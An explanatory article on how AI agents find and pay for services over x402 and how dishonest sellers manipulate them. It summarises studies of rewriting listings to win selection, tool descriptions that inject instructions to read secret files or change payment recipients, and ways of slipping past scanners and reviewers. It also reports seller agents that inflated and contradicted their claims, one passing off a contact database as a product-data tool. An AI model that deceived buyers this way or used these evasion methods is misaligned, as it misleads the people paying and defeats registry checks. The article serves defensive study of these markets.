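# Manipulation resistance of AI agents that find and pay for services

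## How does a software agent find a service and pay for it?

A buyer agent is an AI program, usually running on a large language model, that takes a task from a person or firm, looks for outside services that would help, and pays for them without anyone approving each purchase. Most of these services are things software can sell to other software over the internet, such as a weather reading, a web search, computing time or a cleaned-up dataset. The seller may be a firm, a program or another AI agent. Manipulation resistance is the extent to which the buyer agent still bases its choices and payments on the facts about a service when a dishonest seller tries to sway it by other means.

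In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, released x402, an open protocol in which a web server answers a request with a price and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, had reserved for decades. The x402 Foundation, which launched under the Linux Foundation in April 2026, now manages the protocol. Before x402, software could buy from other software, but a person first had to open an account with each seller, enter a card and copy an access key into a configuration file. With x402 an agent can pay a seller the first time it encounters one, so a person no longer checks the seller while setting up an account.

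### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a buyer agent is planning deliveries in San Francisco and needs the current weather there, a lookup that costs 0.01 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a blockchain token that its issuer promises to redeem for one US dollar. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains x402 with a similar purchase.

The agent first searches a registry, which is a catalogue of paid services. Coinbase runs one for x402 called the Bazaar. The agent sends it a query in ordinary language and can add filters. A sample query in Coinbase's *Discover services (Bazaar)* looks for a city weather forecast at no more than five cents. The Bazaar returns at most 20 listings, ranked by a combination of relevance and quality. Each listing gives the service's address, description, price and accepted forms of payment, and the Bazaar shows alongside it the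 number of calls and distinct payers over the past 30 days. The language model reads these results and picks a seller. x402 has no rules for this choice, which depends on how the model interprets some short texts and a few numbers.

Payment then runs as follows, in the order that Coinbase's *How x402 works* gives:

1. The agent requests the weather from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with status 402, the price, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
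3. The agent signs a payment of 0.01 USDC and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. The server forwards the payment to a facilitator, the intermediary that checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator reports whether this one is valid.
5. The server does the work, here a lookup in its weather data.
6. The server tells the facilitator to settle. Settlement is the step at which money finally changes hands: the facilitator submits the transfer and 0.01 USDC moves to the seller's address.
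7. The server returns the weather, together with a confirmation of the payment.

The whole exchange can take a second or two. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the facilitator never holds the money; it only broadcasts what the buyer has signed. It also cannot redirect the payment, because the signature covers the amount, recipient, network and expiry time, and changing any of them makes the signature invalid. However, the signature does not tie the payment to a particular resource, as Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*.

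The order of the last three steps matters most for the buyer, because the buyer agent pays before it sees any part of the answer. The seller's server does the work after the facilitator confirms that the payment is valid, and it delivers the result after the money has moved. No one in the sequence checks the weather data itself, since the facilitator examines only the payment.

A developer can leave all of this to the model. Coinbase's *Discover & pay over MCP* describes a server that provides tools for searching the Bazaar's catalogue and calling the services found there. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools.) One setting determines whether the client software automatically pays and retries when a server requires payment, or stops so that a person or another program can check the price first.

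### Money that does not come back

In a card payment, the merchant's side pulls the money from the buyer's account, and the card network can return it. In a stablecoin payment, the buyer pushes the money to the seller by signing a transfer, which the blockchain records. Coinbase describes settled payments as irreversible under x402's two ordinary payment schemes, which charge either a fixed price or an amount up to an agreed ceiling. The buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends the money back in a new transfer. Coinbase acknowledges that this "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay".

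People who pay by card have two protections that an agent in this market mostly lacks. The first is that a shop must have an account with a bank or payment processor to accept cards, and the provider checks who the shop is and what it sells. An x402 seller needs only a web server and a blockchain address. The second is the chargeback, which lets a cardholder dispute a payment and have the bank take the money back from the merchant. Banxa's *Crypto chargebacks explained* traces chargebacks to the US Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 and explains that they work because nearly every card purchase can be reversed, with the buyer returning faulty goods and getting the money back. Buyers who pay with stablecoins tend to lose this right even at ordinary shops. Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks* quotes the policy of the shopping platform Shopify, under which customers cannot open disputes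 on orders they paid for in USDC. Banxa and Spark are both vendors with an interest in cryptocurrency payments, but their account agrees with Coinbase's.

The gap has reasons besides neglect. A buyer can't return data such as a weather reading. If payments for data were reversible, a dishonest buyer could read the answer and then reclaim the money, so irreversibility protects honest sellers from fraud. The payments are also too small to cover the cost of investigating disputes. Coinbase charges a seller $0.001 per settled payment after the first thousand each month, which is a tenth of the price of the one-cent lookup, and having a person review a complaint would cost far more than that.

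Some safeguards remain. Coinbase's facilitator screens the blockchain addresses of both payer and recipient against sanctions lists and for signs of financial crime, but it doesn't check whether sellers deliver what they sell. A developer can cap each payment, cap total spending over a period, or restrict the agent to a list of approved payees. Caps limit how much money the agent can lose on a bad choice but don't help it choose better. A list of approved payees keeps out unknown sellers, but it also prevents the agent from buying from new services it finds, which is what makes an open market useful.

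### Where the listings come from

A service enters the Bazaar's catalogue when Coinbase's facilitator settles a first payment for it, with no registration form required. The listing appears about 10 to 15 minutes later. Coinbase's guide for sellers, *Get discovered (Bazaar)*, lists making that first paid call as a step for the seller, so a seller can enter the catalogue by paying itself as little as a cent. The seller also writes the description, up to 500 characters, and supplies the sample inputs and outputs. More than 23,000 resources have entered the catalogue this way.

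Ranking depends partly on how well a listing matches the query and partly on signals that Coinbase computes every six hours: how many distinct buyers and payments a service has had, how recent the payments are, and how complete its description is. A service that goes 30 days without a payment drops out. These signals may well correlate with quality, but they don't measure it directly, and the seller controls how complete the description is. Coinbase tells developers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement", and makes no claim about whether a listed service works or gives correct answers. It also offers a free test for unfamiliar services, which checks only that the address responds, asks for payment and has a valid catalogue entry, so a weather service that returns made-up data would pass.

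Some lists of services are curated. Coinbase features a small group of services that have been available at least 99 per cent of the time over 30 days and that its staff judge to be good. Circle, the company behind USDC, runs a separate registry, which Circle's *Discovery API* describes as curated, with continuous sanctions screening of sellers. An agent that buys only from such lists encounters fewer unknown sellers but also has fewer sellers to choose from.

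### Identity and ratings

An agent that has found an unfamiliar seller may want to know whether anyone has dealt with it before. ERC-8004 (Ethereum Request for Comments 8004), a draft standard for the Ethereum family of blockchains, is the main open attempt to provide that information. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file, where the owner declares the agent's services and their web addresses. The Reputation Registry stores feedback, which consists of a numerical score, up to two free-form tags naming what the score measures, such as uptime, and a link to a longer file that can, but need not, include proof that the reviewer paid for something. The registry rejects scores from an agent's registered owner and operators, but it identifies them only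 by their blockchain addresses. The Validation Registry would hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of it on the three blockchains they studied up to mid-May 2026.

A buyer agent can check these records before it signs a payment and add feedback afterwards, but an x402 purchase requires neither.

Four standards besides x402 come up repeatedly in this market:

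- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google donated to the FIDO Alliance, lets a user sign a mandate, a record of what an agent may buy and for how much.
- The Machine Payments Protocol, or MPP, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, lets software pay within a web request by stablecoin, card or bank transfer.
- ERC-8004, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, is for finding agents and recording their identity, reputation and checked work.
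- ERC-8183, by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, holds the money for a job in escrow until someone judges the work.

Of these, only ERC-8183 withholds payment until the work has been evaluated. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve systems and standards for trade between agents and finds that AP2, x402 and MPP authorise payments without establishing that the work meets the buyer's requirements. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence of what the user approved and what the merchant offered, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the procedure for resolving disputes outside its scope.

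### A larger job

Suppose the same firm has a file of 40,000 supplier records. It wants the duplicates removed, the remaining records sorted, and a two-page summary of what they show. A seller offers to do this for 10 USDC. A program can check the sorting and the duplicates, but a reader has to judge the summary.

Paying first is riskier for a ten-dollar purchase than for a one-cent one, partly because more money is at stake and partly because it costs more to learn whether the seller is reliable. Paying in advance makes sense on average when *q* × *v* is greater than *p*, where *q* is the chance that the seller delivers acceptable work, *v* is what the work is worth to the buyer and *p* is the price. For a given *q*, this condition is the same for both purchases if the ratio of value to price is the same. But learning *q* by trying the service costs more when the price is higher. An agent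 can try an unknown weather service for a cent and drop it if the answer looks wrong, while one failed trial of a ten-dollar data-cleaning service costs as much as a thousand lookups.

The seller's temptation differs too. An honest weather lookup costs the seller almost nothing to provide, so faking it saves little and may lose a repeat customer. Someone who takes 10 USDC and disappears saves the whole cost of the job. Against this, the larger price leaves room for protection. A check that costs ten cents would be absurd for the lookup, at ten times its price, and adds one per cent to the cost of the job. (A low price does not always mean a small loss, of course. A firm that sends its vans out on a false forecast loses far more than a cent.)

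Paying only after delivery would reverse the problem, since the buyer could take the cleaned file and keep the money. The usual solution is escrow. Under ERC-8183, the buyer deposits the 10 USDC in a contract on the blockchain and the seller submits the work. An evaluator, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, then releases the money to the seller or returns it to the buyer. If the evaluator doesn't decide before a deadline, the buyer can reclaim the money. With this arrangement, the buyer doesn't need to trust the seller as much but has to trust the evaluator much more.

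### Six stages, and what can go wrong at each

Sun and colleagues divide an agent's task into six stages, from discovery to dispute. The table shows the 10 USDC job at each stage, along with the main opportunities that stage gives a dishonest seller. In the table, Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party controls but presents as independent. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

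| Stage | What happens in the 10 USDC job | What a dishonest seller can try |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent searches a registry and compares listings and ratings | A listing worded to sway the model; false claims of ability; Sybil identities that post praise or make purchases |
| Negotiation | Buyer and seller agree on the price, the deadline and the test the work must pass | Persuasive messages, inflated opening prices, prompt injection |
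| Execution | The seller cleans the file and writes the summary | Copying the supplier data; overstating computing time where the price depends on it |
| Verification | A program or an evaluator compares the work with the agreed test | A false claim of completion; poor work dressed up to win approval; collusion with the evaluator |
| Settlement | The escrow pays the seller or refunds the buyer | Collecting on an approval that belongs to other work or rests on no evidence |
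| Dispute | The parties contest the outcome, and ratings change | Denying or withholding records; gaining influence over whoever decides |

The one-cent lookup follows a much shorter version of the same sequence. The agent accepts the posted price instead of negotiating, and there is no verification or dispute step unless the buyer adds one. A seller of lookups therefore has the most to gain at the discovery stage, because almost no steps remain between the agent's choice and the payment.

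In the longer job, each stage depends on the others, and Sun and colleagues find that failures typically occur between stages. For example, a registry can correctly confirm who a seller is without showing that the seller can sort a file, and an escrow contract can correctly pay out on the approval of an evaluator who never opened the file. An acceptance condition and a receipt should connect these steps. The acceptance condition is a test, agreed in advance, that the work must pass. The receipt is a record that ties the decision to accept to this particular task, output and condition, and it protects the buyer only if the escrow contract checks it before paying.

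### What manipulation resistance requires

The research literature offers an exact starting point. Sun and colleagues call an agent's decision robust to persuasion if messages from the other party that leave the relevant facts unchanged also leave the decision unchanged. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so for them the requirement applies to probabilities. With *F* for the facts about the services on offer, and *m* and *m′* for two ways of presenting them,

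P(choice | *F*, *m*) = P(choice | *F*, *m′*).

Manipulation resistance covers more than wording, because sellers can easily change other things too. The agent's choice should also stay the same when a seller creates extra identities, and payment should not depend on a claim of delivery that the work itself doesn't support. No real system can be expected to achieve full invariance, so what matters is how far a system falls short. Sun and colleagues therefore ask for bounds on how much influence extra identities can gain and on how often, or at what cost to the attacker, faulty work is accepted.

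An agent's choices must also respond to changes in the facts, shifting towards the service that is cheaper, more accurate or more reliable. An agent that chose sellers at random would be invariant to how they worded their descriptions, but it would be useless as a buyer.

"Facts" here means what is true of a service, whether or not its listing is accurate. Facts can be hard to separate from presentation, since a clearer description may tell the agent something true and relevant that a vaguer one left out, and an agent that responds to it has not been manipulated. Experimenters avoid this problem by keeping the service fixed and changing only its presentation, so any shift in the agent's choices must come from the presentation.

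Stronger payment security does not make an agent resistant to manipulation. A signature proves that the agent authorised a particular payment to a particular address, and it is just as valid when a misleading listing has led the agent to the wrong seller.

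## Can a seller write a listing that agents prefer to better ones?

A listing earns its seller money only if the registry's search shortlists it and the language model then chooses it. Both steps rely largely on text that the seller wrote, so a seller can raise its chances at each step without improving the service.

### From the catalogue to the shortlist

*MagicSelector* (2026), a paper on how agents choose tools, explains that closely comparing every entry with every request becomes impractical as a catalogue grows. (In this literature, a tool is any outside function an agent can call, free or paid.) A fast program therefore filters the entries first. It usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and ranks entries by how closely their numbers match the query's.

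A seller can raise its listing's search score by adding a few words. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested this on 100 popular entries from ClawHub, a public registry of "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. They added about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to each entry, or about 1 per cent of the average file. They used a search program to pick tokens that improved the entry's match with a target query. When an OpenAI embedding model scored the match, the altered entry beat the original in 86 per cent of cases. Ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category, the altered entry reached the top three 56 per cent of the time, while an average entry would do so about 14 per cent of the time.

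Popularity signals weaken the attack but don't stop it. Saha and colleagues also used a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, which adds a bonus for downloads. An altered entry with an average number of downloads still beat the baseline in 74 per cent of cases. New entries with no downloads won 94 per cent of the time at launch and 40 per cent an hour later. Coinbase's Bazaar also weighs past buyers and payments, so the same method might work there, although the study didn't test this. A seller can also crowd the shortlist with many of its own listings, as in *ToolFlood* (2026), which aims to hide valid tools from the agent altogether.

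### Winning against equal rivals

A seller that wins at the second filter takes trade from its rivals, but the buyer loses little if the service is as good as the others. If it is worse, the buyer bears the loss in quality. A description can also change how an agent uses a tool after choosing it, which can do damage even if the tool works perfectly.

Most experiments use rival services that are equally suitable. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five suitable real services and 100 user requests for each task. An attacking language model rewrote one service's name and description, then revised them over up to ten rounds based on how often the agent picked that service. It couldn't change the service itself or the inputs it accepts. The original listings were picked about 20 per cent of the time on average,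 as expected from an even split among five services. The best rewritten listings averaged between 34 and 82 per cent, depending on which model was choosing.

The table gives the average percentage of requests that went to the attacker's service. It also includes a much cruder attack, in which Sneh and colleagues added the same few sentences of praise and invented endorsements to every description. The columns on neutral rewriting cover a defence discussed below.

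| Model choosing | Original listing | ToolTweak | ToolTweak after neutral rewriting | ToolTweak tuned to beat the rewriting | Fixed sales text | Fixed sales text after neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20 | 82 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19 | 49 | 30 | 38 | 56 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19 | 74 | 63 | 68 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 51 | 33 | 45 | 89 | 23 |
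| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 34 | 27 | 34 | 38 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 46 | 34 | 47 | 61 | 33 |

The crude attack did better than the tailored one on five of the six models, so a seller needs neither skill nor data to exploit this weakness. The tailored attack still reached about 60 per cent when the attacker could see neither users' requests nor competing listings, compared with about 80 per cent when it could see both.

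Li and colleagues ran a similar test with x402 services. They imitated Bazaar-style search over a public catalogue of these services and added one seller with crafted text in each of 12 categories. For each of 15 queries per category, three models each chose from a shortlist of ten, for a total of 540 decisions. MiniMax-M2.7 chose the crafted listing in 71.8 per cent of its valid decisions, GPT-5.3 in 69.4 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 in 68.8 per cent.

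In another part of the same study, a single added seller with merely realistic details won 27.5 per cent, so crafting the text seems to add about 40 percentage points. That is a better baseline than the 10 per cent expected from an even split among ten listings, because many real listings in a catalogue match the query poorly. Crafting the text costs almost nothing beyond hosting. The researchers never bought anything from the added sellers, so the experiment measures where the payment would have gone but not what the buyer would have received.

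An attacker doesn't need access to the agent it wants to fool, either. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) tests an attacker that has never seen the target agent, its instructions or its users' requests. The attacker practises on a substitute model, Llama-3.3-70B, using invented requests, and then publishes the description that worked. The target agents chose from ten tools. Four models that weren't used for practice chose the attacker's tool 82 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 chose it 92 per cent of the time in one of the two test sets. Preparing a description took under five minutes of computing per task.

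Those percentages look higher than ToolTweak's partly because the attacker's tool faced less competition. In the main tests it seems to have had only one real competitor, so an even split would have given it half. When three legitimate tools could also do the job, its share was 76 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under an even split.

### Winning with a worse service

In most of these experiments the rival tools do the same job, or the researchers never run them, so a choice that the seller has swayed costs the buyer nothing that anyone can measure. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, make this criticism of earlier attack studies. If prices are equal, the average loss per purchase is

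loss = Δ × (*v*₁ − *v*₂),

where Δ is the rise in the probability that the agent picks the attacker's service, *v*₁ is what the better service is worth to the buyer and *v*₂ is what the attacker's is worth. For identical services the bracket is zero, however large Δ is. (The honest rivals do lose money, which matters to them and eventually to the market.) A high selection rate from ToolTweak is therefore no estimate of how much buyers would lose.

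*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) comes closer because it measures Δ when one tool can't do the job. In each trial, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. Wang built both listings from the same blocks of text and added empty praise to only one. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capability. When both tools could do the job, four kinds of praise together raised the praised tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

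Whether praise led the models to choose an unsuitable tool depended on why the tool was unsuitable. Neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the region or language the request needed, however much praise its listing contained. But praise made both models more likely to pick a tool whose numerical limit was too low, raising the rate from 16 to 51 per cent for nano and from 0 to 21 per cent for mini. Nano did worst when it had to compare different units. Asked to handle a 300 MB file, it chose a tool limited to 5 MB over one limited to 2 GB in half the trials without praise and in 80 per cent with it.

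One of Wang's cases resembles the 10 USDC job of cleaning supplier records. The request involved 250,000 rows of data, but the weaker tool could handle only 1,000. Praise raised the rate at which nano chose the weaker tool from 3 to 13 per cent, while mini never chose it, with or without praise. If the same ten-point shift applied to the cleaning job, and the unsuitable seller returned nothing usable, the praise would cost a buyer using nano about one dollar per job on average. This figure is only an illustration because Wang's tools existed only as listings.

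Wang calls the main results provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases, and separated numerical limits from other limits only after seeing the data. On a held-out set of tasks, praise again drew nano, but not mini, towards tools with limits that were too low. Better models may well make fewer of these mistakes. Discouragingly for honest sellers, a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, won about as many extra choices as a single superlative.

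### Steering the agent after the choice

An agent usually reads its tool descriptions in the same text as its instructions and the user's request. It uses the descriptions both to choose a tool and to fill in the call, for example with a file name or payment recipient. An attacker can exploit this by writing a description that presents the attacker's chosen value as a normal part of using the tool.

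*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a project report. The altered description leads the agent to open a file containing a secret access key instead. The file-reading tool does what the agent asked, so its operation looks normal. The same method could change the recipient the agent enters in a payment tool. An x402 signature would not prevent this, because it protects the recipient's address only after the agent has filled it in.

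The researchers tested the attack on 109 tasks from three collections, with six models. They counted a success only if the agent called the right tool with the attacker's value and none of five detection programs flagged the description. Success rates in the three collections averaged 94, 82 and 64 per cent. The two higher figures seem to rest on only 16 and 18 tasks, so the third deserves the most weight. Users in the third collection stated the exact value they wanted, which made it harder for a description to replace that value. This suggests that buyers can reduce the risk somewhat by giving the agent exact values wherever possible.

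A listing that contains a harmful instruction may do damage even if the agent doesn't choose it. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes attacks in which the instruction sits in the description of a tool that the agent never selects. Reading the description can be enough, so a poisoned listing can do harm while the agent is still comparing services, before the seller has sent a message or been paid.

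### Rewriting listings in neutral language

One way to keep sales language from swaying the model is to remove it before the model chooses. Sneh and colleagues had the buyer's own model restate every description in objective terms. This worked well against the fixed sales text, whose share on Grok fell from 89 to 23 per cent, close to an even split.

Rewriting was less effective against ToolTweak, removing about three fifths of the attacker's gain on Gemini but only about a fifth on GPT-OSS. The researchers had told the attacking model to work its bias into factual-sounding claims, which a neutral summary can easily preserve. The defence also left tool names unchanged, although names matter a good deal. In one test, agents chose two identical tools at very different rates when their names differed only in the final digit. When the attacker practised against an agent that used the defence,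 it recovered at least some of its lost gain on every model, and all of it on Llama and Qwen.

Honest sellers lose little when a registry rewrites listings to delete empty praise, unless the rewriting also drops a true and useful detail. A model can't reliably tell an accurate "fastest" from a false one. Neither Sneh and colleagues nor Wang measured how much honest sellers lose when true details are dropped.

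Warning an agent about promoted tools is easier than labeling them, but less effective. In an exploratory part of Wang's study, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models. A "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five. Dishonest sellers won't label themselves, so the registry would have to identify which ones to label.

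### Filtering suspicious text

A filter is meant to keep manipulative listings out without altering the others. One common method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that text written to attack a model reads oddly. In the detailed results of *ToolTweak*, the attacker's descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average than the human ones, and the two ranges almost completely overlapped. Sneh and colleagues conclude that a simple cut-off would be ineffective, although the paper's abstract lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce bias. The manipulated descriptions tended to be much longer, so a classifier using both length and perplexity might work better. The researchers left that for later work, and a seller could respond by writing shorter descriptions.

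Scanners built to detect manipulated descriptions catch crude attacks but miss most careful ones. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, three scanners flagged every description that used a conspicuous tag to mark an instruction as important, but no detector flagged more than 4.25 per cent of the descriptions from the new attack. People did no better when asked to rank descriptions from one (most suspicious) to six (least suspicious), giving the new attack an average rank of 4.00 and the honest descriptions 4.03.

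The descriptions in *Subverting Tool Arguments* were about as hard to catch. Five detectors together flagged none of them in two of the collections and 19 per cent in the third. With three further defences operating while the agent was running, the attack still succeeded in 51 to 81 per cent of cases. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because each defence uses a model to judge whether an instruction looks illegitimate, and the descriptions contain a plausible specification instead of an order.

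The five detectors flagged at most 1.3 per cent of honest sellers' descriptions. A stricter one, DataSentinel, flagged between 86 and 100 per cent of them, probably because honest tool descriptions are also phrased as instructions ("execute the query"). Retraining the agent's model on examples of the attack worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 84 to 38 per cent. But in ordinary use, the retrained model chose the right tool 78 per cent of the time, down from 93, so honest sellers would lose some sales.

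### Fixed data fields

A registry could show the agent a set of fields, such as maximum file size or number of results, in place of free prose. Wang tested this on the cases where praise had hidden a limit that was too low. When the listing was in prose with praise, nano picked the capable tool 49 per cent of the time. Putting the limits in fields while keeping the sales text raised that to 75 per cent, and also removing the sales text raised it to 88 per cent. Nano's rate was 84 per cent when the prose had no praise, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise. For mini, the fields alone made no difference, and removing the sales text added 13 points.

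Fields also made nano less sensitive to the order of the listings, which is a separate weakness. When two listings were identical, both models picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Registries can shuffle results so that the same seller doesn't benefit every time, although this doesn't improve any single choice.

A seller can defeat this defence by entering a false number in a field, and Wang did not test any way of verifying the entries. But fields replace vague boasts with claims that somebody can check later. They also disadvantage honest sellers with unusual services, whose main advantage may not fit any of the registry's fields. A registry could keep the prose for people to read and withhold it from the agent, though someone would have to add new fields as new kinds of service appeared.

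### Trial calls before a larger purchase

Trying a service is the most direct way to check its description, but none of these attack experiments lets the agent do so. The nearest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who ran ten commercial tools for Amazon data before studying their listings. All ten were advertised as sources of Amazon data, but four answered none of the 360 test questions, so trying any one of those questions would have revealed the problem with each of the four.

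Trials work less well on a seller that cheats only sometimes. If it gives bad answers to a randomly chosen fraction *f* of calls, it passes *n* trials with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A seller that fails one call in five passes a single trial 80 per cent of the time and ten trials about 11 per cent of the time. The buyer also needs questions it already knows the answers to, and a seller can behave well until the trials are over.

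For the 10 USDC job, the agent could first send 100 of the 40,000 records, which would cost 2.5 cents at the same rate. This would test whether the seller can find duplicates, but it would reveal little about the two-page summary of the whole file. Paid trials cost honest sellers nothing and let new ones prove themselves, whereas free trials use up sellers' computing time and attract people who never intend to buy. No trial protects against a poisoned description, because the agent reads the description before its first call.

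### Review at registration

A registry can also inspect each listing before admitting it. Saha and colleagues rebuilt a review process like ClawHub's, with a rule-based scan, a language model as reviewer and a malware check. They tested it by inserting harmful instructions into 47 clean skills, making two versions of each. When the instructions were blunt, the system flagged all 94 versions, 68 per cent as "malicious" and the rest as "suspicious". A registry that blocked the first group but only attached a warning to the second would still have offered about a third of the harmful versions.

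Rewording the instructions as routine operations let 74 per cent escape the block. Trying to persuade the reviewing model to approve them was much less effective. The most successful method was to place the harmful instruction after the first 10,000 characters of a file. The reviewer read no further than that, so every such version got through. Reading whole files would close that gap but require more computing. A Bazaar description is limited to 500 characters, which is too short for this method to work.

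Blocking everything suspicious would hurt honest sellers. Of the 100 popular skills in the initial sample, only 47 were in English and clean on all three checks. Some warnings may be justified, but a registry that admitted only clean entries would reject or delay many of its most popular skills.

This kind of review looks for dangerous instructions, and a listing that merely exaggerates contains none. Li and colleagues propose that x402 registries also reject claims that nobody can verify, but they have not tested the proposal. Checking claims would slow down additions to a catalogue that now admits a service automatically after its first payment.

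Checking descriptions also doesn't stop a seller who exploits names. Language models sometimes recommend skills that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of the invented names and wait for agents to request it. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that all 12 configurations it tested recommended nonexistent skills, at rates from 6.5 to 62 per cent across 15,000 prompts. Letting the model look up real entries before recommending one cut the rate by 38 percentage points. The paper recommends that registries reserve the names models tend to invent, so that nobody can claim them.

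## Do listings stay accurate when seller agents simply compete?

The attacks described so far were deliberate attempts to steer the buyer. Tang and colleagues tested what happens when a vendor has an AI agent write its listing with an ordinary commercial goal, such as winning more customers, and no plan to deceive anyone. The seller agents exaggerated under all five models tested. The exaggeration was mild under four of them, but under the fifth it was so severe that buyer agents ended up choosing almost at random.

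### Real tools with known answers

The tools came from the Apify store, an online marketplace for programs that collect data from websites. Tang and colleagues searched it for "amazon" and "instagram" and kept the ten most-used tools for each platform, at most one per vendor. Each test question asked for one field, such as a price or a follower count, for one product or account. Each platform had 360 questions, covering twelve fields for each of thirty products or accounts.

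Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer each question. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92 per cent of the questions, while the four tools mentioned earlier answered none. A buyer choosing a tool at random would succeed 28 per cent of the time, and one that always picked a suitable tool would succeed 98 per cent of the time. For Instagram, these figures were 35 and 94 per cent.

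Each tool then got its own seller agent. The agent received the vendor's original description, the tool's input format and one real output record. It could also see every rival's listing and how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. It was told to get selected more often in the next round, and it could either rewrite the description or keep it. The prompt contained no instruction to be honest and no suggestion to exaggerate. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model.

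The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For each question, a buyer saw ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each, in random order and under code names, and called one of the tools. Combining two platforms, two buyers and five seller models gave 20 markets. In the first round, buyers chose from the vendors' own descriptions. Sellers could rewrite them before each of the 19 later rounds.

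### Measuring exaggeration

The study tracks four quantities:

- Claimed fields are those of the twelve that a seller names in its description.
- Contradicted claims are claimed fields that are missing from the output record the seller received. They measure honesty.
- Unmet claims are claimed fields that the tool returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. They measure accuracy.
- Buyer success is the share of questions for which the chosen tool returned the requested field.

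A seller can make an unmet claim in good faith. If its sample record includes a sales rank, it may reasonably advertise sales ranks, even though the tool finds them for only a few products. A contradicted claim doesn't prove the seller lied either, because a field missing from one record may appear in another. But sellers running on different models all worked from the same records, so this can't explain differences between models. A language model counted the claimed fields, and a second model from another company agreed with 97 to 99 per cent of its decisions.

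### Two outcomes

The number of claimed fields grew in all 20 markets. Tang and colleagues call this growth "toolflation", by analogy with money that loses value as more of it circulates. Under every model, some of the new claims were inaccurate. The vendors' own Amazon descriptions contained 0.4 unmet claims on average. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

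The gap in contradicted claims was even wider. The Gemini sellers' final descriptions averaged 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model's sellers averaged more than 0.8. The vendors' original descriptions already had about 0.5 on Amazon, so sellers using the other four models added few, although they didn't remove the existing ones.

The table shows how this affected the market, in percentages. The best tool's share is the percentage of choices that went to the tool that could answer the most questions, averaged over the two buyers. Where the buyers' success rates differed, the table gives them as a range. Figures for the seller models are averages over the last five rounds.

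| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyer success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyer success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors (starting point) | 63 | 87–89 | 80 | 74–80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 91–92 | 75 | 78–92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 83–93 | 65 | 89–92 |
| Grok 4.6 | 47 | 89–94 | 43 | 90–93 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 87–90 | 86 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 29–31 | 16 | 40 |

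Under the first four models, buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below its starting level. In 11 of the 16 markets it ended higher, because sellers named specific fields and buyers could identify the capable tools more easily. The vendor of the best tool often did worse, losing customers to other tools that could also do the job.

With Gemini sellers, average buyer success fell from 89 to about 30 per cent on Amazon, close to random choice, and from 77 to 40 per cent on Instagram. The sellers had copied the most popular listings until the descriptions were nearly alike. In one round, six Amazon descriptions opened with the same sentence. Buyers then chose the first tool listed 61 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 25 per cent in the other markets. The choice was in effect random because the list order was random. By the end, between a quarter and two fifths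 of choices went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

One of these tools was a database of Amazon sellers' contact details, which could answer none of the 360 questions. The Gemini agent selling it at first described it accurately and got no customers. From the fourth round, the agent presented the database as a product-data tool, copying the wording of real product-data tools, and buyers chose it as many as 53 times a round. The agent twice went back to an accurate description, and both times its sales stopped until it copied the others again. In the markets where Claude Code bought from sellers running on the other four models, the same database had an accurate description and no customers at the end of the experiment.

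### Why a claim that everyone makes is worthless

Suppose three of ten tools can answer a question, which is close to the Amazon average. If those three sellers and one other claim the field, a buyer that picks among the four succeeds three times in four. If all ten sellers claim it, the buyer succeeds three times in ten, just as it would without reading the listings. In general,

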